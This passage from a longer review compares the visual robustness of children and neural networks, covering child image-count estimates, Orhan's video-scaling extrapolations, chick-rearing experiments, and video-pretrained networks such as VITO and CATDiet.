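On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, shape bias was 0.88 in the youngest children, between 0.91 and 0.94 in the older children, and 0.97 in adults. The appendix to the preprint, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), gives much lower figures for the networks. VGG-19, an older and simple network, had a shape bias of 0.08, and ResNeXt, a stronger network trained on the same ImageNet pictures, had 0.26. BiT-M and SWSL, which were trained on far more images, reached 0.57 and 0.56. SWAG, which was trained on the most images of all, scored lower than these two, but its exact figure is uncertain because the shares listed for shape and texture add up to 110%.

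People of different ages also made mistakes more like each other's than like the networks'. On the noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.361 between age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. As the noise got stronger, people of all ages agreed more with each other about which pictures were hard. So a network that matches a teenager's accuracy on noisy pictures may still fail on different pictures than the teenager does.

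In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) considered whether late processes such as memory could explain this gap. The presentation and response times in the earlier experiments might have allowed these processes to change people's answers after an initial stage at which people and networks were more alike. Klein and colleagues concluded that the differences are already present early in visual processing.

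### Preschoolers and very brief pictures

Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues (2025) tested younger children with even shorter exposures. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* found that children as young as three could identify objects in sparse or disrupted pictures shown for 100 milliseconds, with masking patterns before and after each picture. An earlier conference version, *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), describes children of 3 to 5 who saw objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds with their outlines complete, perturbed (visibly disrupted, not adversarially attacked) or partly deleted.

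The researchers compared the children with a range of networks, some with features borrowed from biology and others optimised for recognition. The networks matched the children only if they had received more examples of objects than a child could ever experience. The announcement from Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg works, differs slightly, saying that the only models that did better than the children had more visual experience than a human could have.

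This extends the result from Bern to three-year-olds and to pictures with very little surface texture. ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, so sparse outlines put them at a particular disadvantage. The experiment may therefore measure the kind of evidence a network has learned to use as much as the number of images it needed.

Other researchers place the end of this development much later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (2024) cites earlier studies in which recognition amid clutter, noise, abstraction or unusual lighting did not become adult-like until at least age 10. It links this to the slow growth of long-range connections in the brain, which may carry prior knowledge back to visual areas. Some of the disagreement comes from how robustness is measured. The children in Bern also became more accurate with age, and only the proportion of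 accuracy they kept on distorted images was adult-like at 4 to 6. But if development does end later, experience has more time to affect it. The Bern study tested only two kinds of distortion, too few to settle the question for clutter or unusual lighting.

### Counting a child's images

To compare children with networks, Huber and colleagues needed to express a childhood as a number of images. Our eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. The researchers treated each rest, called a fixation, as one image. The total is

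$$N_{\text{fix}}=T_{\text{awake}}\times f$$

where $T_{\text{awake}}$ is the number of seconds a child has been awake since birth and $f$ the number of fixations per second. They took $f$ from a study in which children inspected pictures. At about the age of five, a fixation lasted 390 milliseconds on average, which gives 2.56 per second. The preprint estimates that a child of 5.13 years, the average age of the youngest group in the noise experiment, has been awake for 99.41 million seconds. Multiplying the two gives about 254 million fixations.

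This waking time is probably too high. It comes to 14.7 hours a day over the child's life, yet the same researchers put an infant's waking time at 11.5 hours. If we assume 12 hours a day for exactly five years, the child has been awake for

$$12\times 3600\times 365\times 5\approx 78.8\ \text{million seconds}$$

and has made about 202 million fixations. The difference is small compared with the next choice, which is how often a child's view changes enough to count as a new image. A toddler who plays with one toy for ten minutes makes about 1,500 fixations, but few people would call that 1,500 different pictures. Huber and colleagues therefore gave four estimates, ranging from a new image at every fixation to one a minute.

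| A new image every | Published estimate, age 5.13 | Same waking time, divided directly | 12 waking hours a day, age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 254 million | 254 million | 202 million |
| Second | 84.8 million | 99.4 million | 78.8 million |
| Eight seconds | 10.6 million | 12.4 million | 9.9 million |
| Minute | 4.2 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |

The published estimates differ from the results of direct division because the researchers reduced the number of fixations by factors of 3, 24 and 60. A five-year-old makes sixty fixations in about 23 seconds, so the published "one a minute" is closer to one every 23 seconds. The child's count varies by a factor of almost 200 across the table.

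The researchers call the number of fixations a natural upper limit and the other three estimates "reasonable guesses". They acknowledge that the calculation assumes static images are a meaningful unit of visual experience. A child sees continuous movement and chooses where to look. For a fairer comparison, they suggest training networks on video of the relevant objects and then testing them on distorted still images.

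### Comparing the child with the networks

The number of images a network is trained on also depends on whether one counts repeats, since training usually goes through the same collection several times. Repeats aren't entirely redundant, because developers usually crop, flip or recolour an image differently each time.

| Network | Distinct training images | Presentations including repeats |
|---|---|---|
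| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 94.7 million |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115.2 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

Huber and colleagues averaged accuracy over the stronger distortions in both experiments and plotted it against these counts. They suggest comparing a network's presentations with the two higher human estimates, and its distinct images with the two lower ones. VGG-19 and ResNeXt had about as many presentations as the youngest children had fixations or waking seconds, but were 15–30% less robust. SWAG came within two percentage points of the children aged 13 to 15 (0.642 and 0.659). Children that age have made about 779 million fixations, so SWAG needed roughly nine times as many images, even if every fixation counts as a new image.

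The comparison is much closer when only distinct images are counted. BiT-M was about as accurate as a child of 6 or 7, and it was trained on 14 million photographs, which falls between the published eight-second estimates for the two youngest groups of children (10.6 million and 16.9 million). By this count, the network and the children reached about the same robustness with about the same number of images. Children are therefore more data-efficient than SWAG and SWSL on any of the counts, but whether they are more data-efficient than BiT-M depends on whether repeated images count as experience.

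The age trend is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how we count a network's images. By the preprint's estimates, a 28-year-old has made about 2 billion fixations, eight times as many as a five-year-old. Yet the two ages differ little in how well people keep their accuracy under distortion, and the difference should be large if robustness grew steadily with visual input. Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness is unlikely to come merely from accumulating experience with distorted images.

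Experience could still explain robustness if the first few years are enough. Four-year-olds have already seen a great deal, and the experiment could not test younger children, so it cannot show when robustness first appeared. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports from brain scans that two-month-olds' brains already respond differently to different categories of objects. But an infant's brain can distinguish objects in clean pictures without being able to recognise them in noise.

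### Extrapolating from 54 days of video

The photographs in these comparisons are very different from what a child sees. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, asked how much video resembling ordinary visual experience a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. He combined SAYCam with three collections of adult headcam video and 430 films, which he included because watching films is a common pastime. This gave him 1,301 hours of video, or about 54 days played continuously, which he sampled at five frames per second.

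Orhan trained networks without labels, using temporal classification and DINO, the two methods that did best on infant video in the previous section. He trained them on all of the video and on single continuous stretches containing 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it, repeating the smaller samples three times. He then fine-tuned each network, training all of its weights further on a small set of labelled pictures. For the main test, he used 13 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, about 1% of the training set.

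This test copies an earlier experiment by Russakovsky and others, in which two trained people worked from 13 example pictures of each category. They could give each picture five labels, and made an error if none of the five was correct. Their error rates were 5.1% and 12.0%, so Orhan set human level at 90% accuracy on this "top-5" measure. After training on all of the video, temporal classification reached 42.6% and DINO 43.7%.

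To estimate how much more video would close the gap, he fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of hours:

$$A(h)=a+b\log_{10}h,\qquad h^{*}=10^{(90-a)/b}$$

$A(h)$ is accuracy in per cent after $h$ hours of video, $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $h^*$ is the number of hours at which the line reaches 90%. The slope $b$ is the gain in percentage points from ten times as much video. The line reaches human level at about 0.9 million years of video for temporal classification and 1.4 billion years for DINO.

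These figures imply that each tenfold increase in video added about 7 points with temporal classification. A network at 42.6% needs another 47 points, or almost seven more tenfold increases. With DINO the gain was about 4.6 points, so it would need about ten more. Orhan's data cover only three, from 1.3 hours to 1,301 hours. The estimates therefore assume that the trend continues for two to three times the range anybody has measured, and a small error in its slope causes an enormous error in the estimated number of years. If the gain for temporal classification were 8 points instead of 7, the estimate would fall by a factor of about seven.

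The fit also makes a method that learns well from little data look worse. DINO did about 9 points better than temporal classification after 1.3 hours of video, and the two were almost equal after 1,301 hours. Because DINO started higher, its line is flatter, so it appears to need over a thousand times as much video.

The choice of test made an even larger difference:

| Labelled pictures used in the test | Temporal classification | DINO |
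|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet, all weights adjustable | 0.9 million years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% of ImageNet, all weights adjustable | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, linear probe | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

The estimates are in years of continuous video, so allowing for eight hours of sleep a day multiplies them by 1.5. Doubling the number of labelled pictures reduced them by a factor of more than 100. With a linear probe, the estimate for temporal classification falls within the length of a childhood. Orhan considers the probe irrelevant to the comparison with people, since it learns from more than a million labelled pictures. But he concedes that 13 pictures per category are too few for a fair comparison, because the people in the experiment had already learned to name many of the objects.

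He also cautions that his video came from many people and included a lot of films, so it was probably more varied than any one person's experience, and a network might learn less from the same amount of video from one person. He adds that the straight line must bend at some point, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. He expects the gains to shrink as accuracy approaches the human level, which would make the true requirement larger, but a line can also underestimate the early gains.

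### The robustness benchmarks

Orhan repeated the exercise for robustness, using the 17 sets of altered pictures on which Wichmann and Geirhos compared people with 52 networks. Besides the sketches, silhouettes, stylised pictures, colour changes and noise already mentioned, the sets include edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, contrast changes, rotations, eidolon distortion and pictures without their fine or coarse detail. The networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, after training for this task on the 321 labelled images that the human participants had used to learn it.

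The estimates were larger than those for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Temporal classification would need 33 million years to match people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 million to 2.5 billion. For DINO, the line was so flat that the estimate exceeded a trillion years, which Orhan calls too large to be meaningful. Fine-tuning on an extra 2% of ImageNet's labelled pictures improved accuracy a little but hardly changed the estimates, so they depend less on the labels than the estimates for ordinary ImageNet pictures do.

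None of this work tested worst-case perturbations. The experimenters made the 17 sets without reference to any network, as Huber and colleagues did with their noise and eidolons. Neither of Orhan's scaling studies measured how accuracy under attack changes with hours of video, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Scaling the network and the image as well

Two years later, in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023), Orhan came to a very different conclusion. He points out that the earlier networks were small compared with the brain and received small images. By his rough estimate, the human brain uses about 100 trillion connections for vision, while his largest new network had 633 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that act as connection strengths. The eye has about 6 million colour-sensitive cells, and a standard training image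 has about 50,000 pixels.

He assembled 4,971 hours of video, three quarters of it from Ego4D, the collection of adult headcam video. He took one frame per second and trained masked autoencoders, which alter the training images much less than DINO does. He trained six combinations of network size and image size on each of 13 samples of the video, ranging from half an hour to the full 4,971 hours, for a total of 78 networks.

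Then he fitted all 78 results with a single formula:

$$A=g_n(n)\,g_d(d)\,g_r(r),\qquad g_i(z)=\alpha_i\log z+\beta_i$$

Here $n$ is the amount of video, $d$ the number of parameters, and $r$ the number of pixels in an image. Each of the three terms $g$ is linear in the logarithm of its quantity, with its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the formula has six fitted numbers. Because the terms multiply, each additional hour of video has a larger effect when the network is larger or the images are sharper. In the 2021 formula, the effect of additional video did not depend on network or image size, because neither changed.

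| Test | Scale relative to the largest network trained | Video, in years | Parameters | Image size in pixels | Accuracy with fewer labels | Accuracy with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 (human level 90%) | 1 (measured) | 0.6 | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| | 2 (projected) | 1.2 | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| | 4 (projected) | 2.3 | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |
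| 17 altered sets (human average 72.3%) | 1 (measured) | 0.6 | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 28.0% | 39.0% |
| | 5 (projected) | 2.8 | 3.2 billion | 1064 × 1064 | 34.7% | 52.7% |
| | 25 (projected) | 14.2 | 15.8 billion | 2380 × 2380 | 45.0% | 70.6% |

"Fewer labels" means the same labelled pictures that people had in the original experiments, and "more labels" means adding 2% of ImageNet to those pictures or using it in their place. Each scale multiplies video, parameters and pixels by the same factor. Orhan projects that a model at four times the current scale would reach human-level accuracy on ImageNet from 2.3 years of continuous video. That is about 20,000 hours, which a child who is awake for 12 hours a day reaches by age four and a half. He concludes that very general methods can achieve human-level recognition from human-like experience, at scales below those of a person.

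The two papers don't contradict each other. When Orhan increased only the amount of video for his smallest new network, he again got estimates of between 1 million and 100 million years. The estimate changes when network size and image resolution increase too. The reason for this change matters more to the experience hypothesis than the number of years. Sharper images count as better visual experience, since a child's eyes provide them, but a larger network does not, so part of the projected improvement comes from the network itself rather than its experience.

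The 2023 projection is still an extrapolation, though a shorter one than the 2021 projection. The measured networks varied 10,000-fold in video, 29-fold in parameters and only about 4.5-fold in pixels, and only the largest architecture received images above the smallest size. The step to 952 × 952 pixels is almost as large as the whole range of pixel counts Orhan measured. The robustness projection multiplies the pixels by 25. He tried two other formulas and found broadly similar results, but all three describe the same 78 networks.

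The formula doesn't cap accuracy at 100%. With more labels, projected ImageNet accuracy rises by 10.5 points between twice and four times the current scale, and the same gain from another doubling would bring it to 104%. Actual accuracy has to level off, possibly before 90%.

The labels matter here too. With the same labelled pictures that people had, the projected network reaches 83.5% on ImageNet, short of human level, and 45.0% on the altered sets, where the human average is 72.3%. It comes close on the altered sets, at 70.6%, only with more labels. This needs 14.2 years of continuous video, or about 21 years for someone awake 16 hours a day. That amount is not absurd, since the human average comes from adults. But the children in Bern, at ages 4 to 6, already kept their accuracy about as well as adults, which the projected network would not explain even if the formula held.

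Measured results are more modest. In Orhan's 2021 paper, his largest network got 39.0% of the altered pictures right with more labels, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

### What an image count leaves out

The fixation count and the hours of video include only what reaches the eyes. Orhan describes two replies to the large gap he found in 2021. An empiricist may say that a child's other senses and its own actions supply the missing information, and a rationalist may say that evolution supplied it before birth. He thinks each side still has to demonstrate its claim with numbers. The empiricist would have to show that the extra input is large enough, and the rationalist would have to build a network that learns faster with human-like assumptions.

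Some evidence supports the empiricist reply. Huber and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and Xu in which networks trained with simulated touch as well as sight formed representations that changed less when the viewpoint or the object's orientation changed. However, this result concerns viewpoint, and it is not obvious how touch would help with salt-and-pepper noise.

Huber and colleagues argue that evolution would have favoured brains that learn robustness from little data. Animals need to recognise food and predators in the dark, rain and fog, but one lifetime is too short to collect the billions of images that robust networks trained on. An earlier version of their study, *A Four-Year-Old Can Outperform ResNet-50*, already credited information processing "optimised during evolution". If they are right, inherited structure gives children some of the information that networks have to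 get from images. The number of fixations then understates the information available to a child, and it can't be used to estimate how much was inherited.

Huber and colleagues suggest that people also create additional training data by recombining remembered scenes while imagining or dreaming. As an example, they cite a network by Deperrois and others that alternates between processing real images and "sleep" phases. In some sleep phases it reconstructs stored images with parts disturbed, and in others it generates new images from mixtures of several memories. The sleep phases made its representations more robust. If children do something similar, they may learn from far more images than they have seen, and a comparison that counts only fixations would overstate their efficiency.

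## Learning from the continuity of video

The order of a child's views carries information that a count of images leaves out. If a cup is on the table now, it will almost certainly still be there half a second later, even if the child's head has moved and a hand now covers the handle. Temporal classification on SAYCam used this continuity over episodes of about five minutes. A network can also be trained to keep its features nearly the same across two views a moment apart, so that they come to describe the cup rather than the viewing angle or the hand.

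Learning from the continuity of video should make networks more robust to natural changes, because video is full of them. It is much less obvious that it would also make them more robust to worst-case perturbations.

### Two frames as a matching pair

One way to do this is a contrastive loss like the one Orhan and colleagues used on SAYCam, whose temporal version already counted neighbouring frames as matches. Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, used two frames of one video clip as the matching pair:

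$$L_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\bar z_j)}{\exp(z_i\cdot\bar z_j)+\sum_n\exp(z_i\cdot\bar z_n)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are two frames of the same clip, and $n$ runs over frames from other videos. The network's output for frame $i$ is $z_i$, a list of numbers. A bar marks outputs from a second, slowly changing copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so the result is large when the outputs agree. Training reduces the sum of $L_{ij}$ over all pairs of frames from a clip.

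Suppose frame $i$ shows a cup from the front, frame $j$ shows the same cup after someone has turned it, and frames from the other videos show a mug and a dog. If the products with $z_i$ are 2 for the turned cup, 1 for the mug and 0 for the dog, the fraction is $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1)=0.67$ and the loss is 0.41. If turning the cup changes the network's output so much that the cup's product is only 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.18. The loss is also higher, at 1.10, if the network gives every image the same output, because all three products are then equal and the fraction is a third.

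The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which training moves $z_i$. With $p_j$ for the fraction above, and $p_n$ for the same fraction with frame $n$ on top,

$$-\frac{\partial L_{ij}}{\partial z_i}=(1-p_j)\,\bar z_j-\sum_n p_n\,\bar z_n$$

When the cup's product is 0.5, this pulls the output towards the turned cup with weight 0.69 and pushes it away from the mug with weight 0.51 and from the dog with weight 0.19. The strongest push is away from the mug, the image that the network most easily confuses with the cup.

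When the matching pair is two altered copies of one still picture, the network learns to ignore only the changes that the developers chose, such as position, size and colour. Cropping a photograph of a cup cannot show the side facing away from the camera. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that artificial alterations cover only a small part of the changes in pose, viewpoint and motion that natural video contains. However, two video frames may have nothing in common, for example because the camera has turned away, and training then pushes the network to match unrelated things.

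### Chicks raised with smooth and unsmooth objects

The biological motive for this kind of training comes largely from newborn chicks, which can walk on their first day and which experimenters can raise so that they see only chosen objects. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how Justin Wood's laboratory does this. In one of Wood's earlier experiments, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on an object they see early in life, meaning that they become attached to it and stay near it.

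In the second week, the screens showed the familiar object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other, and the chamber recorded where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object across 11 viewpoint ranges they had never seen, even where the new view differed more from the familiar view, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did.

*A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* (Wood, 2016) tested whether smooth motion matters by raising some chicks with virtual objects that moved smoothly and others with objects that moved unsmoothly. The first group learned to recognise colours, shapes and colour-shape pairings, while the second was severely impaired. *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience* (Wood and Wood, 2018) then tested recognition from new viewpoints. Chicks raised with a smoothly moving object formed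 representations that were specific to that object and tolerated changes of viewpoint. Chicks raised with an unsmoothly moving object were less able to tell objects apart and less tolerant of new viewpoints.

Smooth visual input clearly helps chicks learn to recognize an object across viewpoints, but it may not be required. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, another experiment from the same laboratory, chicks saw only three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, instead of the smooth animation at 24 frames a second shown to earlier chicks. Many still built a representation that held across viewpoints.

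The role of speed is less settled. Wood and Wood (2016), in *The development of newborn object recognition in fast and slow visual worlds*, studied whether chicks need to see slowly changing objects to recognise them from new viewpoints. Related work had reported that chicks with equal experience of slow and fast objects preferred the slow ones. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, could not reproduce that preference and, with objects like those in the original study, found a strong preference for fast rotation. However, Lemaire measured which objects chicks like to be near, and a chick may recognise an object it does not prefer.

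Human infants also start with slow input. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby*, a project page on object recognition in infants and machines, reports that headcam scenes change slowly in the earliest months and that faces, ceilings and other large, stable things often dominate them. Quicker changes come later, when infants reach, sit and crawl. Researchers cannot raise a child in a world without smooth visual change, so all the causal evidence comes from chicks. That evidence concerns viewpoint, colour and shape. The chicks were not tested on recognising objects in noise or on images optimised to fool them.

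### How VITO learns from web video

Parthasarathy and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed VITO, a method meant to produce a network that takes in single images but has learned from video. They started with the data, because ordinary video collections had made poor training material. In one comparison, they used the same contrastive method to train networks on single video frames or on ImageNet photographs, then tested how well the networks learned to outline objects. Networks trained on frames from Kinetics, a collection of clips of human actions, scored 6.8 points lower than those trained on ImageNet, and networks trained on frames from AudioSet, another large collection, scored 5 points lower.

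They therefore built a collection called VideoNet. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they retrieved 5,000 clips with the category's name or a synonym in the title. They ran a classifier already trained on ImageNet on the first 100 frames of each clip and kept the clip only if the classifier's top answer was the right category for at least one frame. They also dropped clips shorter than ten seconds. This left 1.18 million of the 5 million clips, or at least 3,300 hours of video, about 17 times as much as SAYCam has from child S.

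This selection makes VITO a weaker test of the experience hypothesis than it first appears. VITO learns without labels, but its training videos were selected by a network trained on more than a million labelled pictures. A child's surroundings are not filtered this way, and a child does not see a thousand categories in equal proportions.

VITO takes each training example from a 2.56-second stretch of video. It picks frames at random, so two frames are on average about 0.85 seconds apart. It then applies the usual kinds of artificial change to each frame, which are cropping, mirroring, blur and colour changes, so the natural changes between frames add to the artificial ones. The smallest crop allowed is 40% of the picture, compared with the 8% usual for photographs, because video frames often contain several objects and two very small crops could easily show different ones. Clips half as long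 gave worse results in the test of outlining objects, and clips of 3.2 seconds gave about the same.

The last part is attention pooling. A network like ResNet-50 divides an image into a coarse grid and computes a list of features $h_p$ for each position $p$. Most networks then average over the grid. VITO uses a weighted average:

$$\hat h=\sum_p m_p h_p,\qquad m_p=\frac{\exp(a_p)}{\sum_q\exp(a_q)}$$

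A small two-layer network computes the score $a_p$ for each position from the features, and the formula on the right turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a bird covers 5 of 49 grid positions, plain averaging gives those positions about 10% of the weight, while attention pooling can give them nearly all of it. VITO uses attention pooling on two grids, one finer than the other.

The small network receives only one frame at a time. To lower the loss, it has to predict which parts of that frame will also appear in the other frame and distinguish this video from others. In one example it attended to a bird and ignored the background, which was just as stable but less distinctive. In another it attended to a static picture and ignored the moving cartoon characters beside it. Attending this way may reduce the overreliance on backgrounds seen in the headcam networks, but Parthasarathy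 and colleagues did not repeat the test with objects on new backgrounds.

### Neighbouring frames and natural corruptions

Ordinary classifiers often change their answer between video frames that look almost identical to a person. Shankar and others built a benchmark for this, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which they published in 2021. It starts from a clear "anchor" frame $x$ with the correct label $y$ and adds the similar frames up to $k$ steps before and after it, a set we can call $N_k(x)$. A network $f$ gets credit only if it labels every one of them correctly:

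$$A_k(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in N_k(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

At $k=0$ this is ordinary accuracy on the anchor frames. At $k=10$, the set extends about a third of a second in each direction if the video runs at 30 frames a second. Like worst-case error, the measure takes the worst result over a set of images, but here the set is about twenty recorded frames, whereas an attacker can choose any image within the budget.

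Parthasarathy and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet for each network and then ran this test. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs collected because classifiers get them wrong. These are sometimes called natural adversarial examples, though they were not optimised to fool a classifier. The table also gives the share of anchor accuracy that each network kept, and its error consistency with people on pictures described below.

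| Network | Anchor frame | All frames within ten | Share kept | ImageNet-A | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 67.7% | 52.4% | 77% | 2.2% | 0.329 |
| ImageNet, MoCLR (contrastive) | 64.7% | 50.0% | 77% | 3.7% | 0.335 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 65.2% | 52.0% | 80% | 5.0% | not reported |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 65.2% | 51.6% | 79% | 2.1% | 0.389 |
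| Video, VIVI | 57.9% | 36.5% | 63% | 0.5% | not reported |
| Video, CycleContrast | 50.4% | 30.1% | 60% | 0.4% | not reported |
| Video, VITO | 70.6% | 57.2% | 81% | 5.4% | 0.422 |

The network trained with labels lost 15 points within ten frames, so for more than a fifth of the anchor frames it recognised, it got at least one neighbouring frame wrong. VITO was the most accurate on both measures, leading the labelled network by 3 points on the anchor frames and 5 on the harder measure. But it was not much steadier than the others. It kept 81% of its anchor accuracy, and DINO, which trained only on still photographs, kept 80%. VITO already had most of its lead over DINO on the anchor frames, and that lead may come from training on frames that look like the test frames.

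Two older methods that learned from video, VIVI and CycleContrast, did much worse on this test than any of the networks trained on photographs. If continuity alone produced stability across frames, they should have done well. They did badly even on the anchor frames, which suggests that their training data or objectives gave them poor features for recognising ImageNet's categories.

The researchers tested robustness to corruptions with ImageNet-3DCC, which adds effects such as fog, camera flash, poor focus, motion blur and camera shake in a way that accounts for the depth of the scene. They measured how many points of accuracy each network lost compared with clean pictures. VITO lost the least at all five severities, and at the highest severity, its advantage over the labelled network was about 10 points. They found similar results with flat noise and digital artefacts.

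The measure favours networks with lower clean accuracy. VITO's linear probe got 66.2% of clean ImageNet pictures right, and the network trained with labels got 76.1%. If VITO starts about 10 points lower and loses 10 points fewer, the two have about the same accuracy on the most corrupted pictures. VITO would still keep a larger share of its clean accuracy, which is a form of robustness, but a user who wanted the most correct answers in heavy fog would have little reason to prefer it.

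### VITO and adversarial training

The adversarially trained network in the table had learned to resist perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1. VITO beat it on neighbouring frames, ImageNet-A and the corruptions, and Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that video may provide "a more general form of robustness" than adversarial images do. They deliberately chose benchmarks that were as natural as possible, so they showed this advantage only for natural changes, which adversarial training was not designed to handle. They did not test any of the networks with an optimised attack, which is what adversarial training is designed to resist.

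The adversarially trained network also did slightly worse on the video frames than the ordinary network trained on labels. Its robustness to small adversarial perturbations did not carry over to the changes between one frame and the next, even though those changes look tiny to a person.

### Agreement with people

One test of whether VITO judges images as people do used ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of a picture people consider important for recognising it. The researchers correlated these human maps with importance maps for each network, and scaled the result by how well people agree with each other. VITO scored 47.7, compared with 34.4 for the labelled ResNet-50, 21.4 for MoCLR, and 45.5 for a network trained to match human maps. VITO's maps came from its attention weights, while those of the other three networks came from gradients, so some of VITO's advantage may be due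 to the kind of map.

The error-consistency figures in the table come from four sets of altered pictures used in earlier comparisons of people and networks: edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, low-pass filtered pictures and pictures with uniform noise. All four remove or disturb texture, so they favour networks that use shape. The scores are scaled so that 1 is the consistency between people. VITO reached 0.422, and its accuracy was also the closest to human accuracy, with an average gap of 0.157 against 0.215 for the labelled network.

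The adversarially trained network came second on both measures, ahead of MoCLR and of a network trained on pictures with altered textures. Learning from video is therefore only one way to make a network's mistakes somewhat more human-like. R3M, a network trained with a time-based contrastive loss on adults' headcam video, scored only 0.054. Parthasarathy and colleagues think that what it learned from this video transferred badly to ImageNet's varied categories, since its linear probe got only 13% of the clean pictures right.

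R3M, VIVI and CycleContrast make it hard to credit VITO's results to continuity alone. VITO also used selected data, larger crops and attention pooling. The researchers varied these parts separately, but mainly measured how well the network outlined objects. They report no robustness scores for a version trained on the same clips without pairing frames over time.

### Pairing frames without the other changes

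*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison on a smaller scale. Its training programme, CATDiet, has three parts, two of which change the colour and sharpness of the images during training. The third, the temporal part, leaves the images unchanged and trains the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames of a video. The control condition, Non-Smooth, does this only for different crops of the same frame.

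The training videos came from CO3D, and in each one a camera circles a single object such as a chair, a bicycle or a cup. Cai and colleagues used ten categories with about 4,500 objects and took ten frames from each video, so neighbouring frames were about 36 degrees apart. They fitted a linear probe to recognise the ten categories and tested it on images of objects the network had not seen, both clean and with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities.

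With the temporal part alone, a ResNet reached 60.9% accuracy on clean frames and an mCE of 86.2, meaning its errors on corrupted frames averaged about 86% of those of AlexNet, an early image classifier used as the reference. Cai and colleagues report that this beat the Non-Smooth control on both accuracy and mCE, but they show the control's scores only in a bar chart without figures, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The temporal part also lowered mCE for the three other combinations of network and training method they tried.

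A further experiment replaced real neighbouring frames with artificial ones, made by warping a single frame as if the camera had moved. Here the temporal pairing was one part of a longer training run, and the other parts stayed the same:

| How the matching frames were made | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Real neighbouring frames | 83.0% | 58.4 |
| Every other frame replaced by a warped one | 82.4% | 60.4 |
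| Warped versions of a single frame only | 70.6% | 73.0 |

Warping cannot reveal the far side of an object, so this is good evidence that real new views provide something artificial changes do not. However, the last condition also removed the video's other real frames as partners, so the network may have lost variety as well as continuity.

Smoothness seems to matter less here than it did for the chicks. When Cai and colleagues halved the step between frames, mCE was 58.7, and when they doubled it, mCE was 57.7, slightly better than at the original step. If ten frames cover the circle, a doubled step is about 72 degrees, which is not smooth motion. The loss uses the video mainly to identify pictures of the same object, so it's enough that the object stays in view. Chicks may depend on smooth motion for a different reason, for example to follow the object in the first place.

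### Why continuity may not reach optimised perturbations

There is a simple argument that continuity should do little against an attacker. Between two nearby moments, a video frame $x$ changes by a small step $\Delta$ along some direction $v$ in the space of pixel values. The network's features $\phi$ change by approximately

$$\phi(x+\Delta v)-\phi(x)\approx\Delta\,J v$$

where $J$ is the matrix that gives the effect of each pixel on each feature. Matching the two frames makes $Jv$ small. It does so for the directions that occur in video, such as those in which an object turns, a camera pans or a shadow moves. An attacker can pick any direction $\delta$ within the budget. We can write $\delta$ as a part that lies along the natural directions and a remainder:

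$$J\delta=J\delta_{\text{natural}}+J\delta_{\text{rest}}$$

Training on video shrinks the first term and puts no direct limit on the second.

The natural changes seen in video probably cover only a small fraction of the directions in which an image can be perturbed. If the changes around one image span 1,000 independent directions, which is a generous estimate, they cover less than 0.7% of the 150,528 dimensions of a standard image. If the network's sensitivity is spread evenly over all directions and training removes it completely from those 1,000, overall sensitivity falls by only about 0.3%, and the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that fools the network grows by about the same amount. The figure of 1,000 is illustrative and sensitivity is not spread evenly in practice, but the true number would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

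The argument could be too pessimistic for several reasons. Neighbouring frames also differ in camera noise and compression, which affect pixels in a great many directions, so matching them may reduce sensitivity to random pixel changes. This would help only on average, though, and an attacker looks for a direction in which it did not help. Because a network uses the same weights for every image and every direction, making it stable in some directions may also make it smoother in others. As with the headcam networks, larger margins between categories could also mean that an attacker needs to make larger pixel changes.

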